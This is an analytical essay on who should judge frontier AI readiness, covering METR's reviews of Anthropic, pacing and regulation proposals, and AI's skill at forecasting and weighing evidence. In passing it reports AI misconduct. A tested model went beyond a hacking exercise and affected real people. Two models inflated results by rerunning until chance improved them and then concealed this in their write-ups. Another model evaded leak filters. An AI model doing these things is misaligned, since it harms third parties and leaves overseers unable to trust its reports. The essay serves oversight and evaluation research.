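*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August edition for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling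 out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a system is judged safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that judgment stops applying as its successors improve. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

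The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their evidence included about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

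| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. In the public August report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate in the private version was less certain. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97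 from one of the private indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than to what it had observed from current ones.

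If a company's estimate of acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, the company can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold of two, so its decision rule has to cover that uncertainty. Anthropic's rule partly does, because it counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. A clearer rule would treat the threshold as crossed once the company could no longer rule that out.

### Evidence that only the evaluator can see

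METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

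Anthropic has a reasonable argument for secrecy. If the details would help other laboratories automate their research, publishing them would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the same details are commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

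METR's access to newer internal models clearly improved its answer. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The internal models made that explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's reasoning without publishing any secrets.

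### How independent is METR?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the comparison absurd, because a bank can't send its regulator away. Gyges has several other objections:

- METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.
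- It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is the main thing they sell.
- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

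An accounting firm with similar ties to a client would have trouble calling its audit independent. But METR has used its access to publish things Anthropic must have disliked, which is better evidence about its conduct than where it is located. METR also has more money to grow. Its *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, without naming the funders.

Evaluators need fewer staff to find faults than to show that none remain. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found vulnerabilities. Neither exercise could show that the systems were now secure.

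The terms of access have also improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). These protections are useful but still voluntary. METR has been frank so far, but that doesn't show how it would behave if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

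### A discovery about encryption

The judges had a much easier task with mathematical results. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect quantum computers to break some older methods. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

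The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A simple example of such growth is:

steps = *n*^(log₂ *n*)

For *n* = 1,024 this gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for exponential growth. So an attack can be a large theoretical advance and still be far too slow to use.

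In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers addressed the urgent question of whether the new attack threatened systems that people rely on. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two American cryptographic standards. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

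The process worked because the question was narrow, the panel knew the subject and the evidence was public. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that the checking program Lean can verify the proofs, so nobody had to trust Anthropic or its model about the mathematics. Readers of METR's redacted assessment have no comparable way to check it.

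Anthropic still decided to publish, but that decision would have been much harder if the attack had broken a standard in daily use, because publishing would have helped both defenders and attackers. US officials were already dealing with something closer to that problem. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), separate, unpublished discoveries about current cryptography led them to urge a faster switch that week. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the evidence.

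### Sixty days or fourteen

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that Congress require more than voluntary reviews. He suggests five principles for a law on frontier AI:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
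3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. Companies would have to pace the frontier, so that safety and security kept up with what models could do.

The first principle corrects a weakness in release decisions, which can come too late. Employees may use a model for weeks before the public hears of it, and in that time it may help to build the next one. The UK AI Security Institute also found that testing a model can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43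 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As a first step, Anthropic will try a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

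Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but considers it far too short. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much delay it would produce:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
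| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

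Häggström (2026) is angrier in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of Claude remain before nobody can stop the process, and no progress happens during the waits, Anthropic's pledge gains 14 days per generation, or 84 days in total. Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

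Both critics are right that 14 days hardly changes the date. But under the earlier formula for waiting, the value of a wait also depends on what people do with it. Ten business days are two calendar weeks, so Anthropic's period would just about fit the light check that METR gave Mythos 5.1. METR's deeper study of research acceleration took eleven weeks, which would fit within 90 days but not 60. A company that did no extra testing during the wait would gain very little from either period.

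Whether Anthropic should stop on its own depends on how rivals and governments would respond, which is disputed. If a rival filled the gap within weeks, Anthropic would lose its influence and the world would gain little time. But if stopping shocked governments into acting, the world could gain a great deal. Neither Amodei nor Häggström can point to a precedent, because no leading AI company has stopped.

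### Power to block a release

Some proposals would let a government refuse a model rather than only delay it with a waiting period. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the US government should be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. They would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research.

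In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes. Models would have to pass technical tests, and officials could block or reverse the release of any that failed. He wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he extended this proposed power to training and internal use, under a well-defined administrative process.

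The comparison with aviation depends on better tests of AI than anyone has. Engineers know a good deal about how aircraft fail, whereas METR and Anthropic could not settle whether research had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls under any procedure. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts it more than he trusts companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. He would also prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could measure without judging how dangerous each model is.

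David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). An industry captures its regulators when the rules serve established firms, often by keeping out competitors. The size limits in Anthropic's June proposal weaken the charge, because they exempt small companies and put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. But a limit on speed tends to keep companies in their current order, and Anthropic is near the front. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that benefits its author can still be a good one, so legislators have reason to take the idea and have someone else write the details.

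Amodei has also asked for some policies that don't obviously help Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both but considers Anthropic's own safety standard "still woefully inadequate".

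*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would take the decision away from both companies and individual governments. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, possibly for decades, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anthropic's proposed rules start at 10²⁵, so the agreement would ban every new model large enough for those rules to cover. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement, and inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips.

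This plan deals with the problem of rivals, which none of the American proposals solves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. But they admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist. Two governments competing for power would also have their own interests in deciding when it was safe to resume.

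### Knowledge, independence, authority and speed

Each of these judges lacks something that another has.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Best access to models and data | Low; it profits from release | Full over its own models, none over rivals' | Days or weeks |
| METR | Good where the company grants access | Moderate; few formal protections | None | Two weeks for a light check, eleven for a deep one |
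| Panel of specialists | Excellent on a narrow question | Usually good | None | Days or weeks if the evidence is ready |
| National government | Depends on its testers | Free of the company's profit motive, open to political pressure | Could be strong within its borders | Slow to pass laws; agencies can act quickly |
| US–Chinese council | Would depend on inspections | Each side would have strategic interests | Potentially the widest | Unknown |

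Even people inside an AI company can describe their own jobs well without knowing what the whole company is about to produce. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the company's overall progress at about twice the old rate. An engineer who writes code in an afternoon instead of a week still has to wait for a training run, and may learn nothing useful from it. Staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

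Evaluators struggle to be both independent and well informed because the company owns most of the evidence. An evaluator that offends the company may lose access, while one that keeps its distance may miss important evidence. A law could ease this problem by guaranteeing access and letting somebody other than the company choose the evaluator. Amodei's proposal includes the guarantee of access. Anthropic's June framework has developers engage at least one qualified evaluator themselves, so they can choose a lenient one unless the government's standards are strict.

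Authority is the largest gap. METR could find it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, but it could not require the company to act. A government that had the power to block a model but no testers of its own would have to rely on the developer's account of the danger. NIST could respond to the lattice results within three days because it already employed people who understood them. An agency that started hiring only when a dangerous model arrived would probably not have the staff in place by the time the company wanted an answer.

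## Whether an AI system could make the judgement

An agency that was still hiring could have an AI system read a developer's 186-page risk report in minutes. The system could also assess hundreds of narrow uses that no expert committee has time for. The quality of its verdicts would depend on how well it forecasts what a technology will do, weighs the evidence and finds out what the public thinks, and on whether it reaches the same verdict whenever the facts are the same. Researchers have tested all of these skills, but mostly on questions that are much easier to score than readiness.

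### Forecasting against people

ForecastBench continually tests AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

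The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017, or about a year's progress for AI. It expected AI to draw level in November 2026, but in July its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and need more judgement than questions about data series such as share prices.

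The superforecasters last made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that, as the institute acknowledges, becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast* is fair. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants are given the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By 11 August, none of the 527 entries, including the superforecasters', had clearly beaten that price after a correction for the number of entries tested.

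A contest with live human opponents gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. But four of the professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots also did much worse than the top ten, so a government would have to choose its system carefully.

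The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close to doing so (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though he works with an AI forecasting company. A bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup when he wrote.

AI therefore forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. But a readiness judgement may depend on effects decades away. People have forecast such effects badly, and nobody can yet check how well AI forecasts them.

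### Forecasting the effects of a decision

Anyone judging readiness needs to forecast what happens if people use the technology now and what happens if they wait. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

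Even a correct "if" forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all new technologies look safe to a regulator and half look risky. If released, 1% of the safe-looking ones and 9% of the risky-looking ones would do serious harm. The regulator releases 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the share of released technologies that do harm is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%

A forecaster who knew only that the regulator had released a technology would be right to put the chance of harm at 1.8%. But if the regulator released everything, 5% of technologies would do harm. If a legislator took the 1.8% to mean that the regulator was unnecessary and abolished it, the rate of harm would be nearly three times what the legislator expected.

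Alexander explains that an AI forecaster could get closer to identifying cause and effect by working through hundreds of combinations of circumstances, which would take people too long. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* for such a study, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

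Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters underestimated it by more than AI experts did. According to Alexander, the best AI forecasters made the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November. A judge of frontier models who made this mistake would think society had more time to prepare than it did.

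### Finding and weighing the evidence

Cochrane, a network of medical researchers, publishes reviews that gather the studies on a clinical question and draw a conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned more than 9,000 of these reviews into questions and had eight AI systems search for the evidence and write their own conclusions. They blocked the published review and anything that appeared after it. They then split each answer into single facts and measured precision, the share of its facts that the review supported, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall, the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covered. The overall score combines the two:

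F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best system scored 0.337. A system whose precision and recall were both about a third would get that score. Several popular tools, including Google's AI Overview, scored between 0.36 and 0.52 even though they could look up the published answer.

The scoring is strict. Two experts who checked it agreed with each other on only 69% of the facts when judging precision, so a score near 1 is unrealistic. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, dates from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

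AI has had better results with a narrower job. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that carries out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The system found 71.4% of the studies in a human meta-analysis, and its estimate of the effect differed from the human one by 0.12 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. But this was a comparison with a single human analysis. Missing some studies can also be a much bigger problem for a safety assessment than for an average, because a rare harm may be reported in only one study.

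An AI system may also misreport what it found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

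Both models then exaggerated their results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their working notes showed they knew this would inflate it. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. The researchers had to check every result themselves. A regulator relying on an AI-written safety assessment would have to do the same, which would use up some of the time saved.

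*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a related weakness. Agents spent six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what is good enough to publish, and judging readiness also means deciding when the evidence is good enough.

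### Learning what the public thinks

Researchers have tried to make surveys cheaper by having language models answer as if they were particular people. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then answered a standard social survey as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get about 68% right.

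Simulations that use short descriptions of people instead of interviews do worse. The political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT such descriptions of Americans and asked how warmly each person would feel towards various groups. The averages were close to those in a real survey, but the answers varied too little from one simulated person to another. This is a serious fault in a test of consent, because it makes a determined minority hard to see. Small changes in wording also altered the results, as did asking the same question a few months later.

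Simulated people are probably least reliable on new technologies. A model can learn from decades of text how farmers talk about pesticides, but hardly anyone had an opinion about mirror bacteria before 2024. A simulation could still help an agency find confusing questions before it pays for a real survey.

AI can also help real people deliberate. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with small groups in Britain on divisive political questions:

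1. Each member wrote down an opinion.
2. One model drafted several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the rankings to choose one.
4. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people took part in the project. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together. However, the system didn't check facts, and its users never spoke to one another, so a group could agree on a well-written statement based on a mistake about the technology.

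People may also refuse to take part. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by a person, and expected the AI-run one to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away from a discussion about whether to release AI, the result will be more favourable to release than public opinion is.

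### Being right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Every question came from a set of questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. The questions formed 136 families of four slightly different versions, and each model tried every question six times. From these tries, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

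| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If errors were scattered at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Asking it again would rarely expose those errors, so a regulator who got the same verdict five times could still be relying on a mistake.

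Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the text results are a better guide to how a model would handle a case file. On text questions, the nine best models got all 16 right between 83% and 97% of the time. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, though nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again.

About 8% of the wrong answers came from models that gave the familiar answer to a well-known puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A model could make the same kind of mistake with mirror bacteria by recommending the safeguards that worked for recombinant DNA, even though the danger is different.

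### Obstacles peculiar to readiness

Few past cases have a known right answer. Of the fifteen historical verdicts scored earlier, six couldn't be called right or wrong. With so few cases, any measured hit rate is very uncertain. A judge that correctly stopped eight out of ten dangerous technologies could have a true hit rate from about 49% to 94%.

A model's training data also includes the outcomes of famous cases. Removing the names doesn't help much, since any description of a 1950s drug for morning sickness points to thalidomide. Blocking access to the answer is also hard. In the test by Jung and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got round the filters by using a review's identification number, which it had memorised, to fetch the text from another database. Some researchers have trained small models only on text from before a chosen year, such as 1913, but these are much weaker than the models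 a government would want to use.

Adding more copies of a model does little to correct its mistakes if the copies share them. If the errors of any two members of a panel have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging the estimates of *n* members is worth only this many independent ones:

effective members = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Nine copies of a model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent judges. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on four versions of a spatial puzzle and found that 15 failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

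A model might also favour its developer, or a successor it had helped to build. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that some models could recognise their own summaries, and that models which got better at this also rated their own summaries more highly. Rating summaries is very different from deciding whether to release a model, but a company shouldn't be the only supplier of the AI systems that judge its own model.

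Lastly, a model may give people the answer they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model's answers too flattering. An official who asks "Is there any good reason to keep delaying this?" may get a different verdict from one who asks "Is this safe yet?"

An agency could check for several of these faults without knowing the right verdict by changing one detail in a case file and asking the AI system again.

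| Change to the file | What should happen to the verdict |
|---|---|
| Put the arguments in a different order | Nothing |
| Replace the developer's name with a rival's | Nothing |
| Add a note that the minister hopes for approval | Nothing |
| Add strong new evidence of harm | It becomes more cautious |
| Report that engineers have fixed the main fault | It becomes less cautious |

The last two rows are there because a system that always recommended waiting would pass the other three.

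### How to run a fair back-test

A back-test compares a forecaster's predictions, made as if on a past date, with what happened afterwards. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) provides the best template for one. Its 287 questions are posed as of 1 July 2026, after the training cut-offs of the models tested. The agents could search an archive of older material and the live web, but a separate AI reviewer withheld any page that contained information from after that date or had an unclear date. The reviewer saw neither the question nor the outcome, so it could not withhold a page for supporting a particular answer.

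On the 54 questions that also had a market price, the best agents did about as well as the market. But on about a quarter of all the questions, agents on average did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Some followed a public consensus that proved wrong, or applied sound evidence to the wrong case. Two OpenAI models declined to answer some political questions, which would be a problem for a system judging public policy.

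A similar test of readiness judgements could work like this:

1. Choose a field with many decisions, such as new medicines, and a date after the models' training cut-offs.
2. Include every product that regulators allowed after that date.
3. Seal a file for each product with only the evidence available at the time.
4. Give the same files and the same deadline to AI systems and to panels of human experts. Ask both for a verdict and for the probability of serious harm within, say, three years.
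5. Have people who haven't seen the verdicts decide later which products did serious harm.
6. Compare hit rates and false alarm rates.

Suppose 40 out of 400 products turn out to be dangerous. The human panels would have stopped 24 of the dangerous products and 36 of the safe ones, while the AI would have stopped 30 dangerous products and 90 safe ones.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
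| Human panels | 60% | 10% |
| AI system | 75% | 25% |

The AI would have prevented six more disasters but held back 54 more safe products. It would be the better judge only if missing a dangerous product were more than nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. The testers could use the probabilities to make a fairer comparison, by moving the AI's threshold until its false alarm rate was also 10% and seeing how many dangerous products it still caught.

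The test has to leave out products that regulators refused, because nobody learns what those would have done. A bigger problem is that serious harm can take years to appear, and by then the models in the test will be obsolete. Testers could use models whose training ended in 2023 and judge them on what has happened since, but they would learn little about current models. They would also need about 290 dangerous products for each judge to reliably tell a hit rate of 80% from one of 70%, if the judges saw different products. Giving every judge the same files would reduce that number.

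Leaks can also spoil the result. When Wang and colleagues rechecked 3,087 pages with more careful reasoning, they found that the reviewer had let through 14 that contained later information. At that rate, an agent that read 50 pages would have about a one in five chance of seeing at least one such page, though the leaked information might be irrelevant to the question. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that leaks and small samples have weakened earlier claims that AI systems match superforecasters. In one back-test, a system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but the test covered only two rounds of questions, and 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information.

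Nobody appears to have published a back-test of readiness verdicts, whether made by AI or by human panels. Medicines would be the easiest place to start because regulators keep good records and the harms are fairly easy to define. But, as with the human record, a good result there would be little evidence of good judgement about enhanced viruses or frontier models.

### Which decisions can wait for better AI

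Even if AI is improving this quickly, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that leaving the hardest readiness judgements to future systems works only for some problems. They expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in a few years. That would bring new weapons, ways to seize power, and disputes over the rights of digital minds, and people would have to make hard decisions in quick succession.

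MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that we only have to align it and it can then solve the rest. They argue that some challenges will arrive before AI can deal with them, and that some opportunities to act will close early. For example, rules on who may control a superintelligent system have to exist before somebody controls one, because the first to control one could refuse to accept rules written later.

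By the same reasoning, a decision can wait if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime and the better adviser is likely to arrive. The decision to release a gene drive may meet these conditions, although people will die of malaria while the world waits. The decision to build superintelligence doesn't, because people can't ask a superintelligence whether they should build the first one. They could ask a weaker system, but they would have to trust its judgement about something more capable than itself.

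In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't expect several basic disputes about the future and safety of AI to be settled until it is "too late to change course". He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he says he doesn't mean this as a precise figure. He wants to pause development now.

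If Irving is right, an AI system would help less than one might expect, because it might reason about the existing evidence more carefully than people do but couldn't supply results from experiments that nobody has run. Nobody could check its record on this question beforehand, either. His argument doesn't settle what to do about the uncertainty, though. Someone could agree that the answers will come too late and still want to continue because they thought a pause would do more harm than good.

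Another objection is that nobody can consent on another person's behalf. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. A government could learn from a perfect simulation of the public how a vote would go, but the public would never have had the chance to refuse.

Societies do let some people decide for others, however. The British Parliament approved mitochondrial donation without a referendum. Its members had the authority to do so because voters had elected them and could remove them, and because they had to defend their decision in public. A legislature could likewise give an AI system limited power to decide, provided it could take that power back. The system's accuracy would be a good reason to grant the power, but the legislature would still have to vote on it.

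### Adviser, panel member or final decider

Much depends on what happens when the AI is wrong.

| Role | Main advantage | Main danger | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A fast, cheap second opinion | Officials stop checking it | Whether officials decide better with it than without it |
| One vote on a panel | It may avoid mistakes that people make | It settles the close cases | Whether its errors differ from the other members' |
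| Final decider | Speed | Nobody corrects a shared or hidden error | Hit rate and false alarm rate on the same kind of case |

An AI system that only advises officials needs the least proof of reliability, because they can ignore its advice. It could search for overlooked studies, estimate the chance of harm, and make the best case against whatever the officials seem likely to decide. Officials should write down their own view before they see the AI's, because otherwise they may simply adopt the AI's. An agency could test this arrangement by giving AI advice to a random half of its reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

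A panel benefits most from members who make different mistakes, and some evidence suggests that an AI system would make different mistakes from people. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do best on the types of question that people did worst on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects in pictures. It is unknown whether this holds for judgements about readiness.

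An AI system with a single vote can have more influence than it seems to. Suppose four people and one AI system decide by majority, and each person independently has a 70% chance of voting "ready". The people will split evenly in 26% of cases, leaving the AI system to decide. These are likely to be the hardest cases, where its errors are hardest to spot. If all four people consulted the same AI system before voting, it may in effect have five votes.

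To make the final decision, an AI system would need a good record on the kind of case it was judging, and nobody has that evidence yet. The case for letting it decide is strongest when a danger develops faster than officials can meet. A legislature could then let it suspend a release for a few days while people reviewed the evidence, but not let it approve one. A false alarm would delay the release by those few days. If the system missed a hazard, people would be no worse off than without it, as long as they kept their other checks.
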